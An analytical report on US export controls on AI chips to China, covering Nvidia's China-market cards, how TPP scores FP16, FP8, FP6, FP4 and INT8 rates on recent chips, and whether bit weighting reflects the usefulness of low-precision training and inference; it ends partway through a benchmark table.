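On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia said officials were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD's MI308 faced a similar requirement.

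According to the Financial Times, Intel told its Chinese customers what the new limits were. A chip needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- Input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- A combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more

Officials thus closed the gap without changing TPP or performance density. They sent the requirement to companies individually instead of amending entry 3A090, so an exporter who read only the control list would not have found it.

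Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration changed course about three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. AMD got the same assurance. The licence requirement stayed, but officials now intended to grant licences, and both companies reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

Few sales followed, because Chinese regulators first discouraged purchases of the H20 and then banned them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The H20 had been the most powerful American chip that Chinese firms could legally buy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The new policy on H200-class chips raised that limit in January 2026. The Institute repeats an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. That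 is about right for arithmetic, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher.

Nvidia has since stopped selling either chip to China. The H20 and H200 both belong to its Hopper generation. In November 2026, interim chief executive Colette Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

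### Later chips for the Chinese market

Nvidia designed its next chips, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, around the limits at the time. The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card released for China in January 2025, does 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, 1% below the limit. The ordinary RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. A second version of the China card, released in August 2025 after the new licence requirement, has the same arithmetic speed but a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s instead of 1,792.

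The RTX PRO 6000D, a server and workstation card from the same year, has a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s according to Reuters, 2 GB/s below the new limit. If BIS counts the card as a data-centre product, its TPP must also be below 2,400, because its die is about 750 mm². Chinese regulators banned imports of this card and the H20, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

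By late 2026 Chinese companies were trying to buy another card, the RTX Pro 5500. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* describes it as matching the RTX 5090's specifications but with 2.6 times the memory. The version for China is probably slower than the RTX 5090 in at least one respect, because the RTX 5090 exceeds both the TPP limit of 4,800 and the bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s.

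ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered 3 million of these cards for $35 billion, despite warnings that Nvidia could deliver only a tenth of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Another Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gives a larger total and a smaller share. The two reports imply deliveries worth between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that compliant cards and chips for rent abroad were both running short in November 2026.

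According to specifications reported in 2025, the B30A would have been half of Nvidia's flagship B300, with one processor die instead of two and four memory stacks instead of eight. The Institute for Progress calculated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and have more than 18 times the performance allowed by the lowest export threshold. Since the H20's TPP is 2,368 and the lowest threshold is 1,600, these ratios imply a TPP of about 30,000 for the B30A.

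That TPP comes from the chip's 4-bit mode. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so the B30A would score about 20,000 at 8 bits, or 8 times the H20's score. The Institute for Progress itself preferred 8-bit figures when it compared the H200 with Blackwell chips two months later, because AI companies were not known to be training large models at 4 bits. The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to allow exports of the B30A, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have sold it in China since.

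### The best chip the limits allow

Nvidia made most of these products by slowing down existing chips. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied what a designer could achieve by starting from the limits instead. They worked out which parts of a chip the rules constrain, then searched systematically through compliant designs, using language-model prefill and decoding as the test workloads.

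The optimised designs were 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill and 27% faster at decoding. The larger gain at decoding is to be expected, because the rules cap arithmetic but not memory bandwidth.

Other simulations suggest that a decoding chip needs little arithmetic capacity. *SPAD* (2025), which Ning and Wentzlaff co-wrote, proposes separate chips for prefill and decoding. Its decoding chip keeps the H100's memory bandwidth but has less arithmetic capacity, and reaches 97% of a simulated H100's decoding speed. Prefill can run with less bandwidth, taking only 17% longer when the simulated H100's bandwidth was cut by 40%.

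Some designers would give up arithmetic capacity even without export controls. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) recommends doing so on chips for small-scale text generation, because most of the arithmetic units sit idle while taking up expensive silicon. A TPP limit therefore constrains the makers of these chips fairly little.

Ning and Wentzlaff recommend an "architecture-first" approach, in which officials limit specific features of a chip as well as its theoretical peak speed. They tested how well different measures predict performance on real work and found that designs with the same peak speed can perform very differently. Adding limits on architectural features made the range of results up to 42.4 times narrower. They also propose replacing the marketing-based test with a technical one. For example, regulators could define a type of gaming chip whose architecture makes it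 slow at AI.

Ning (2025) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, that the existing rules "seem counterintuitive" from a chip architect's point of view. This criticism is fair for performance density, which a designer can lower by wasting silicon. But the 42.4 figure is a best case from simulated designs, and real chips also differ in software and networking. BIS left memory bandwidth out of its 2006 computer formula partly because of confidentiality, which is less of an obstacle for AI chips because their makers publish the bandwidth on datasheets.

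### Whether bit weighting changed the mix of number formats

There is no public evidence that any designer has changed a chip's mix of number formats because of the bit weighting. The H20 has 15% of the H100's speed at both 16 and 8 bits. The L20 and L2 are exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, like the chips they derive from. For the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia removed whole cores, which slows every format equally.

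64-bit arithmetic is the nearest thing to an exception. The H100 scores 4,288 at 64 bits. An H20 with the same 64-bit rate would have scored far above 2,400, however slow its other formats were, so Nvidia had to cut that rate from 67 TFLOPS to below 37.5. It reduced the rate to about 1 TFLOPS. But the H800 already had the same reduction in early 2023, when the rules still allowed its score of nearly 16,000, so the TPP limit can't have been the original reason for the cut.

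Most designers have little to gain from changing the relative speeds of a chip's number formats. Several formats on a typical chip share the highest score, so the designer has to slow all of them to lower the TPP. On the RTX 4090, for example, Nvidia could have halved the speed of only the 16-bit mode with the less precise accumulator, which is of limited use in training. Even then, the card's 8-bit and 4-bit integer modes would still have scored about 5,285.

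The incentive is stronger for a chip whose modes have different TPP scores. Intel's standard Gaudi 3 does 1,835 TFLOPS at both 16 and 8 bits, so the 16-bit mode sets its TPP of 29,360. Slowing both modes equally to get below 2,400 would leave just under 150 TFLOPS in each, but Intel could have kept the 8-bit mode twice as fast without raising the score. Intel doesn't appear to have published the China versions' rates, so they are the most likely chips to have such a change that nobody outside has noticed.

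The B30A has the opposite imbalance. Its 4-bit mode would put it well above the TPP limit of 21,000 in the January 2026 policy for China, but at 8 bits it would score about 20,000. Nvidia could in principle get below the limit by slowing only the 4-bit mode, which would not affect 8-bit training. The company is not known to have proposed such a version.

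## How FP8, FP6, FP4 and integer rates score on newer chips

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, gets the same score at almost every bit length. Nvidia publishes rates for a board of eight B200s, most of them with sparsity. Dividing by eight and halving the sparse figures gives the dense rates of one chip:

- FP16: 2,250 TFLOPS × 16 = 36,000
- FP8: 4,500 TFLOPS × 8 = 36,000
- INT8: 4,500 TOPS × 8 = 36,000
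- FP4: 9,000 TFLOPS × 4 = 36,000

FP6 is an exception because the B200 runs it no faster than FP8, so it scores 27,000. The highest score counts, so the chip's TPP is 36,000, compared with about 15,830 for the H100. But several newer chips speed up some formats much more than others, and a single format can now raise the score by half.

### Why halving the bits often doubles the speed

The arithmetic units get their inputs from small nearby memories over wires that carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle. Suppose a matrix unit multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks of 16-bit numbers. It reads 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits, and does 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 MACs. At 8 bits, the same 8,192 bits hold 1,024 numbers, enough for a 16 × 32 block and a 32 × 16 block. Multiplying those takes 8,192 MACs and still produces a 16 × 16 block, so the unit does twice the work without reading more bits or writing more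 results.

Each MAC multiplies two inputs, so if both have the same length, the 2 × bit length in the TPP formula is the number of input bits per MAC. TPP is then the number of bits, in trillions, that enter the chip's multipliers every second. For the B200 this is 36,000 trillion bits, or 4.5 petabytes. The chip's main memory supplies only about 8 terabytes per second, so the chip must use each number it fetches hundreds of times to keep its multipliers busy.

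A designer who adds a shorter format to an existing chip can often double the advertised rate without enlarging the main parts of the chip. Weighting by bit length keeps that doubling from raising the chip's TPP. This is a good argument for the weighting, though BIS doesn't appear to have given it as its reason.

StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers doubles the throughput of the same physical array of multipliers. Google's TPU 8t AI chip does 12.6 PFLOPS at FP4 (a PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS), while its predecessor, Ironwood, does 4.6 PFLOPS at FP8. The TPU 8t does 2.7 times as many operations per second, but its TPP is only 37% higher, at 50,400 compared with 36,800, because the rest of the increase comes from using shorter numbers.

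### Rates and scores of current chips

The table below gives dense rates in PFLOPS, or in thousands of TOPS for INT8. Nvidia's figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are preliminary. The B300 appears twice because Nvidia advertises a higher speed for it in the GB300, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips, than on an eight-chip board. The Huawei rates come from *Ascend 910*, an online reference page that took them from the Chinese company's white paper.

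| Chip | FP16 and BF16 | FP8 | FP6 | FP4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia B300 (board) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 rack) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.25 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.52 | 5.03 | 10.07 | 10.07 | 5.03 |
| AMD MI455X | 5.03 | 20.13 | 20.13 | 40.26 | 5.03 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | – | 12.6 | – |
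| Google TPU 8i | – | 10.1 (reported) | – | 10.1 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.92 | – | 1.78 | 0.92 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.03 | – | 2.01 | – |

Each score is the rate multiplied by its bit length. The last column shows the chip's TPP, which is the highest score in its row.

| Chip | FP16 and BF16 | FP8 | FP6 | FP4 | INT8 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
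| Nvidia B300 (board) | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 1,500 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 rack) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 1,300 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 2,000 | 140,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 40,300 | 40,300 | 60,400 | 40,300 | 40,300 | 60,400 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,500 | 161,000 | 120,800 | 161,000 | 40,300 | 161,000 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | – | 50,400 | – | 50,400 |
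| Google TPU 8i | – | 80,600 (reported) | – | 40,400 | – | 40,400 or 80,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 7,780 | 7,350 | – | 7,140 | 7,350 | 7,780 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,750 | 8,270 | – | 8,030 | – | 8,750 |

Every chip here is well above the 4,800 limit, so the choice of format doesn't affect which class of entry 3A090 each chip belongs to. It does affect comparisons between chips and the total TPP of many chips.

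### Nvidia's B300 and Rubin

The B300 does three times as many operations per second at FP4 as at FP8, instead of the usual two. This raises its TPP to 50% above the B200's, even though the two chips have the same FP16 and FP8 rates, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. SemiAnalysis considers the B300's larger memory the more important improvement for running models, but TPP doesn't count memory.

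Published scores for the B300 differ by 11%, depending on whether the analyst scored the chip in the GB300 rack or on the eight-chip board. Nvidia lists 1,080 PFLOPS of dense FP4 for the rack, or 15 per chip, while the board has 13.5 per chip. Similarly, Nvidia's figures for the GB200 rack imply a TPP of 40,000 per B200 chip instead of 36,000. The difference probably comes from clock speed and power limits, because the ratio is the same in every main floating-point format.

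The 4-bit mode also affects estimates of how much computing power companies and countries have. The research organisation Epoch AI uses TPP to convert chip production into H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress made a similar conversion when it estimated that American companies would produce 3.67 million B300-equivalents in 2025, or 13.9 million H100-equivalents. This counts one B300 as 3.8 H100s, the ratio of their TPPs.

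That ratio, 3.8, falls between the chips' peak-speed ratios for 8-bit and 4-bit work. If a program needs 8-bit numbers, a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If it can use 4-bit numbers, the B300 is about 7.6 times as fast, because the H100 has no FP4 mode and has to run the program at its FP8 speed. The 3.8 figure is a reasonable compromise only if the chip's owner does a mixture of both.

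Rubin instead breaks the pattern between 16 and 8 bits. It is 4.4 times as fast at FP8 as at FP16, so its FP16 score of 64,000 is less than half of its TPP. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a B300 in a GB300 rack at FP16 and 3.5 times as fast at FP8, while its TPP is 2.3 times as high.

Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOPS of FP4 for running models on Rubin, which would give a TPP of 200,000. According to Nvidia's footnotes, this is a sparse rate, so it doesn't count towards TPP. The sparse rate is 1.43 times the dense rate rather than twice, which suggests that Rubin skips work in a different way from the fixed two-in-four pattern on earlier chips. Nvidia's chart comparing Rubin with the B200 uses the sparse rate for Rubin and the dense rate for the B200, so it doesn't show the ratio of their TPPs.

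### AMD's FP6 mode

The MI355X, which AMD launched in June 2025, would score about 40,300 if FP6 did not exist. FP16, FP8, INT8 and FP4 all give that result. But AMD lists the same 10.1 PFLOPS for FP6 as for FP4, and each FP6 operation counts for six bits instead of four:

- FP4: 10,066 × 4 = about 40,300
- FP6: 10,066 × 6 = about 60,400

An analyst who checked only the better-known formats would therefore underestimate the MI355X's TPP by a third. AMD could have cut the score by a third without slowing any other format by running FP6 at the FP8 rate, as Nvidia does.

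To run FP6 as fast as FP4, the chip has to supply its multipliers with 50% more bits per second, so FP6's higher score accurately reflects how much data they take in. The MI355X also has a slow 4-bit integer mode. The AMD brochure gives the same rate for INT4 as for INT8, so INT4 scores only about 20,100.

AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, lacks the MI355X's fast FP6 mode. AMD lists 20.1 PFLOPS for both FP6 and FP8 on the new chip, and 40.3 for FP4. Its TPP of 161,000 is 2.7 times the MI355X's, although StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* points out that FP8 and FP4 are four times as fast as on the MI355X. TPP rose less because FP6 had raised the older chip's score, while on the MI455X it runs at only half the speed of FP4.

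The MI455X's TPP is 15% higher than Rubin's. StorageReview advises readers to treat AMD's and Nvidia's rates as advertised peaks, partly because the two companies' 4-bit formats scale numbers differently. TPP also does not account for that difference.

### Google and Huawei

Google's TPU 8i, designed mainly for running models, is difficult to score because public sources give the same peak rate for different formats. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, a technical introduction from Google (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), gives a peak of 10.1 PFLOPS at FP4. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaflops at FP8 for a group of 1,152 chips, which is also 10.1 PFLOPS per chip (an exaflops is 1,000 PFLOPS).

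If both figures are right, the TPU 8i is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, and its TPP is about 80,600. That is 60% higher than the TPU 8t's TPP, even though the TPU 8i's FP4 rate is 20% lower. If heise online attached the wrong format to the total, the TPU 8i's TPP could be as low as 40,400. There is no sparse rate to remove, because TPUs have no hardware for skipping individual zeros. StorageReview explains that numbers move through a TPU's multiplier array on a fixed schedule, and skipping some of them would either stall the array or require extra circuits.

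Huawei's Ascend 950 chips score highest at 16 bits. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech presenting Huawei's plans, gave round figures of 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4, which both score 8,000. The later rates for the Ascend 950PR are 486 TFLOPS at BF16, 919 at FP8 and 1,784 at FP4. These rates don't quite double each time the bit length halves, so the score falls slightly at shorter bit lengths.

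The scores differ between formats because Huawei's published rates add the speed of its vector units to that of its matrix units. The rates fit a pattern in which the matrix units do about 433 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 866 at 8 and 1,732 at 4, and the vector units add about 53 at each length. The matrix units alone would score about 6,930 in all three formats. Including the vector units raises the 16-bit score to 7,780, or 12% more. Exporters usually leave vector units out of the calculation.

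Huawei plans to double the speed with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970, which would give TPPs of about 16,000 and 32,000. *Ascend 910* puts the first version of the 960 in early 2027 and the 970 in 2028. On those plans, Huawei's best chip of 2028 would have a slightly lower TPP than the B200.

### What a multiplier costs

Linear weighting describes the supply of data well, but a multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the significand's length. As in long multiplication on paper, the circuit multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 4-bit significands need 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products, and two 8-bit significands need 64. Exponents only have to be added, which takes much less circuitry.

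The significand lengths below include the leading 1 that chips don't store. For integers, the table counts all the bits.

| Format | Significand bits | One-bit products | TPP weight | Products per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 16 | 7.6 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| INT8 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1.1 |
| FP6 (E2M3) | 4 | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
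| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| INT4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

INT8 needs a multiplier about four times as large as E4M3 does, but TPP gives both a weight of 8. BF16 needs a multiplier about the same size as INT8 does, but has twice the weight. If TPP were meant to measure multiplier circuitry, it would be a poor measure, because the last column would need to be roughly constant but varies by a factor of eight.

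Because of the square rule, short multipliers are also inefficient for multiplying longer numbers. To multiply two 16-bit integers on 8-bit hardware, a program splits each into two halves and multiplies each half of one by each half of the other, which takes four 8-bit multiplications. A chip that does 400 TOPS at INT8 could therefore do at most 100 TOPS on 16-bit integers this way. Its TPP is 3,200, the same as that of a chip whose 16-bit multipliers do 200 TOPS.

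Rubin uses a similar method for scientific work, combining many short multiplications on its tensor cores to reach 200 TFLOPS at FP64, compared with 33 on its ordinary 64-bit units. Even the faster rate would score only 12,800, less than a tenth of the chip's TPP.

### Alignment, accumulation and moving data

FP8 multipliers are smaller than INT8 multipliers, but floating-point addition needs extra circuitry that offsets some of this advantage. The chip must shift floating-point products to line up their binary points before adding them, whereas INT8 products are already aligned. An exact sum of 32 INT8 products fits in 21 bits, while the same sum in E4M3, an FP8 format, needs 43. Even a chip that rounds the E4M3 sum needs circuits to compare exponents and shift the products.

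These extra circuits can outweigh the savings from the smaller multiplier. In *FP8 versus INT8 for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2023), van Baalen and colleagues at the chip designer Qualcomm estimated that dedicated FP8 hardware is 50% to 180% less efficient than INT8 hardware. The multiplier table therefore does not show that INT8 is less efficient in general.

The comparison changes if a chip must also handle FP16 and BF16, as AI chips for data centres do. Such a chip already has circuits for aligning floating-point products, and FP8 can share some of them, so adding FP8 takes fairly little extra circuitry. A fast INT8 mode still needs its large multipliers.

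Multiplying and adding FP4 values takes little hardware. All FP4 values are multiples of 0.5, so a designer can treat them as small integers. Every product is a multiple of 0.25 and no larger than 36, so an exact sum of 32 products fits in 14 bits. The shared scale factor needs more complex arithmetic, but only once per block.

Energy figures for older chips also suggest that arithmetic costs fall faster than bit length. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published estimates for a 45-nanometre process, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

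| | Multiplication | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| INT8, with a 32-bit total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The FP16 operation uses five times as much energy as the 8-bit integer one, while TPP gives it twice the weight. The difference in circuit area is even larger, with Horowitz estimating about 3,000 square micrometres for FP16 and 420 for the integer circuits. The ratios will be different on a modern chip, and adding FP16 products to a 32-bit floating-point total would widen the gap.

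Moving the numbers takes far more energy than multiplying them. Patel and Singh, using Horowitz's work, put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. In proportion, reading an 8-bit number would take about 160 to 325 picojoules, at least 500 times as much as the INT8 operation. The chip can spread this energy over many operations by reusing the number, but the energy per read still depends directly on the number of bits. Gupta and Mugazambi give two reasons for adding FP4 to Google's chips: it reduces data movement and lets larger parts of a model fit into on-chip memory.

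A weight based on all the resources an operation uses would therefore fall between bit length and its square, depending on how often the chip reuses each number. TPP's weight is at the low end of that range for long formats, but it is much easier to calculate because an exporter needs only a datasheet.

### The loss of INT8 on the B300

Nvidia cut the INT8 rate by about 96% between the B200 and the B300. The B200's rate is 4,500 TOPS, while Nvidia's rounded figures for the B300 work out to 188 TOPS per chip on the eight-chip board and 167 in the GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the faster FP4 mode came at the expense of INT8 and FP64.

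Nvidia's trade of INT8 for more FP4 throughput is understandable, because INT8 needs the largest multipliers of the short formats and FP4 needs the smallest. For each FP16 multiplication, the B200 can do two in INT8, which need 2 × 64 = 128 one-bit products, slightly more than the 121 for FP16 itself. Two FP8 multiplications need only 32, and the six FP4 multiplications the B300 can do in the same time need 24. Nvidia hasn't published the circuit layout, so how much silicon this saved is unknown.

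The INT8 cut does not lower the B300's TPP, because only the highest-scoring format counts. The INT8 score fell from 36,000 to about 1,500, which would leave the B300 outside the control entry if INT8 were its only format. But its TPP rose by half. If the cut made room for the faster FP4 mode, it indirectly helped raise the TPP.

Designers have made different choices about INT8 speed. Rubin does only 250 TOPS at INT8. The MI455X runs INT8 at the same speed as BF16, and the two formats need multipliers of the same size. Huawei's chips still run INT8 as fast as FP8.

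A buyer whose software depends on INT8 would learn very little from a chip's TPP. AMD's MI355X and the B300 in Nvidia's GB300 rack have almost the same TPP, at 60,400 and 60,000. But the MI355X is 30 times as fast at INT8 and twice as fast at FP6, while the B300 is 50% faster at FP4.

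## Whether linear bit weighting matches the usefulness of low-precision operations

TPP counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation and a quarter of a 16-bit one. This weighting measures useful computing power accurately only if an FP4 operation does half as much useful work as an FP8 operation.

Consider three hypothetical chips, each of which supports a single format and has a TPP just under the 2,400 limit:

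- 16-bit chip: 150 TFLOPS × 16 = 2,400
- FP8 chip: 300 TFLOPS × 8 = 2,400
- FP4 chip: 600 TFLOPS × 4 = 2,400

If an FP4 operation is v times as useful as an FP8 operation, the FP4 chip has 600v ÷ 300 = 2v times the useful computing power of the FP8 chip. The chips are equally useful when v is 0.5. When v is 0.9, the FP4 chip is 1.8 times as useful at the same score.

Few designers would build a data-centre chip with only one format. Because TPP is the highest score across a chip's formats, they can add 16-bit and 8-bit modes to the FP4 chip, at up to 150 and 300 TFLOPS, without raising its TPP. In practice, the question is usually how much an FP4 mode adds to a chip that already has the longer formats. Nvidia's H20, for example, has no FP4 mode. A newer chip could match its 16-bit and 8-bit rates and also do 592 TFLOPS at FP4 with the same TPP.

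### What scaling laws predict for training

Researchers usually compare formats by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Rounding raises the loss a little, and a larger model or more training can bring it back down. The value of a low-precision operation therefore depends on how many extra operations it takes to reach the same loss.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in FP8, and its 2024 technical report said that training loss in FP8 test runs stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16 runs. TPP nevertheless counts an FP8 operation as only half a BF16 operation.

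For shorter formats, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and fitted a formula to the results. In their formula, rounding makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the real number of parameters, P is the bit length and γ is a constant fitted to the data. The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the stored attention values each lose some precision. They then assumed that the cost of training on D tokens is

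C = (6/16) × N × D × P

TPP weights operations in the same way. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and a chip with a given TPP does them at a rate inversely proportional to P. So the precision that gives the lowest loss for a given C is also the best format for a chip under a TPP limit.

Kumar and colleagues found that this precision was 7 to 8 bits. By their estimate, the FP4 chip would be worse for training than the FP8 chip, so v would be below 0.5 and TPP would give FP4 too much weight. However, they fitted the formula to models that used integers and rounded only the forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and not the backward pass, which calculates the corrections.

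In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) did all of a linear layer's matrix multiplications in FP4, in both the forward and backward passes. They estimated that, relative to FP8, a model trained this way behaved as if it had 64% of its parameters and had seen 94% of its training data. Matching an FP8 model therefore takes 1 ÷ (0.64 × 0.94) = 1.66 times as many operations, so v, the usefulness of an FP4 operation relative to an FP8 one, is about 0.60. Because the FP4 chip does twice as many operations per second, it has 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 times the useful computing power of the FP8 chip.

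These efficiencies come from models with only 30 million parameters, and they depend heavily on software. For an older 4-bit integer method, Castro and colleagues measured efficiencies of 0.50 and 0.15, which would make each of its operations worth less than a tenth of an FP8 operation.

The value of low-precision operations may also change with the scale of training, in which case no fixed weight can be right for both small and large training runs. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) concludes that when computing power is limited, the most efficient precision rises with the amount of training data. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that the point at which a chip rounds its numbers affects how quickly the error falls as computing power grows.

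### Large training runs in FP4

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, its 4-bit format in which 16 numbers share a scale. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

The method used several techniques to limit rounding errors. For some multiplications, the engineers mixed the values within small blocks so that no single outlier dominated. They also rounded gradients up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average result equals the original value. For example, 2.2 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so it becomes 3 one time in five and 2 otherwise.

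The two models had similar benchmark scores. The FP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The FP4 model did slightly better at mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse at coding (56.7% against 59.5%).

Nvidia compared two 4-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model with each. After a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, which shares a coarser scale among 32 numbers. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. An MXFP4 operation was therefore only about three quarters as useful as an NVFP4 one in this test, but TPP gives both the same weight.

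This comparison also gives a rough way to convert a loss gap into operations. If closing a gap of one percentage point takes 36% more training, closing a gap of 1.5% takes 1.36^1.5 = 1.59 times as many operations. Each FP4 operation is then worth 1 ÷ 1.59 = 0.63 of an operation in the longer format.

Loss gaps have narrowed since then. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which Nvidia used NVFP4 throughout to train a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens.

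| Model | Compared with | Loss gap | Estimated value of an FP4 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (2025) | FP8 | about 1.5% | 0.63 |
| 8 billion parameters (2026) | BF16 | under 1.2% | 0.69 |
| 30 billion parameters (2026) | BF16 | under 0.81% | 0.78 |
| 550 billion parameters (2026) | BF16 | under 0.4% | 0.88 |

The last row is the least certain. Nvidia took copies of the 550-billion-parameter model at three points in the run and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16. This comparison may understate the gap. The conversion rate also comes from a much smaller model. Large models trained on more data usually improve more slowly, so closing the same gap probably takes more extra training.

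If v were calculated from benchmark scores instead of loss, it would be close to 1 even for the 2025 model. Loss is the more sensitive measure because benchmark scores vary between checkpoints, but buyers care more about what a model can do.

### The layers that stay at 16 bits

None of the four models in the table used FP4 throughout. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, and its FP8 comparison kept about 5%. On a chip that does 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 300 at 8 and 600 at 4, the average rates for those layers would be:

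- FP4 method: 1 ÷ (0.84/600 + 0.16/150) = 405 TFLOPS
- FP8 method: 1 ÷ (0.95/300 + 0.05/150) = 286 TFLOPS

The FP4 mode makes this part of training 1.42 times as fast, not twice as fast. Multiplying by the estimated value of 0.63 gives 0.89, so the FP4 mode would not be worth using. With 15% of the layers in BF16 and the more favourable value of 0.88, the result is about 1.3. TPP gives a chip the same score with or without the FP4 mode, and on these figures that is a fair approximation for training.

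A chip with only FP4 would do much worse. Agrusa and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling, after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4. An FP4-only chip could still emulate BF16 by splitting each 8-bit significand into four 2-bit pieces, but each BF16 multiplication would take at least 16 FP4 multiplications. Its BF16 rate would be at most 37.5 TFLOPS, and it would average about 176 TFLOPS with Nvidia's method. An FP8-only chip needs only four FP8 multiplications for each BF16 multiplication and would average about 261 TFLOPS with the FP8 method.

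The need for longer formats might not last. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small language model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, with no exemption for the first or last layers, and then in BF16 for the remaining 1.5 trillion. The model has an unusual design that normalises its internal values, which may have helped. But the stored weights stayed in BF16, and several other quantities stayed at 32 bits. Training as a whole was only about 20% faster than in BF16, although Nvidia's Blackwell chips have an FP4 peak at least four times their BF16 peak.

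FP4 also works for some training after this first stage. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with NVFP4 for training and FP8 for generating the model's practice answers came within 2% of BF16's results.

### Running models at 4 bits

FP4 operations are more useful for running a trained model than for training one, because errors don't build up over trillions of training tokens. Converting a trained model to a shorter format is called quantisation.

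The best recent evidence is from Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Nvidia converted most of the 120-billion-parameter Super model to NVFP4, then trained it briefly to imitate the original. Across 36 benchmarks, the median ratio of the NVFP4 score to the BF16 score was 99.62%.

| Benchmark | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
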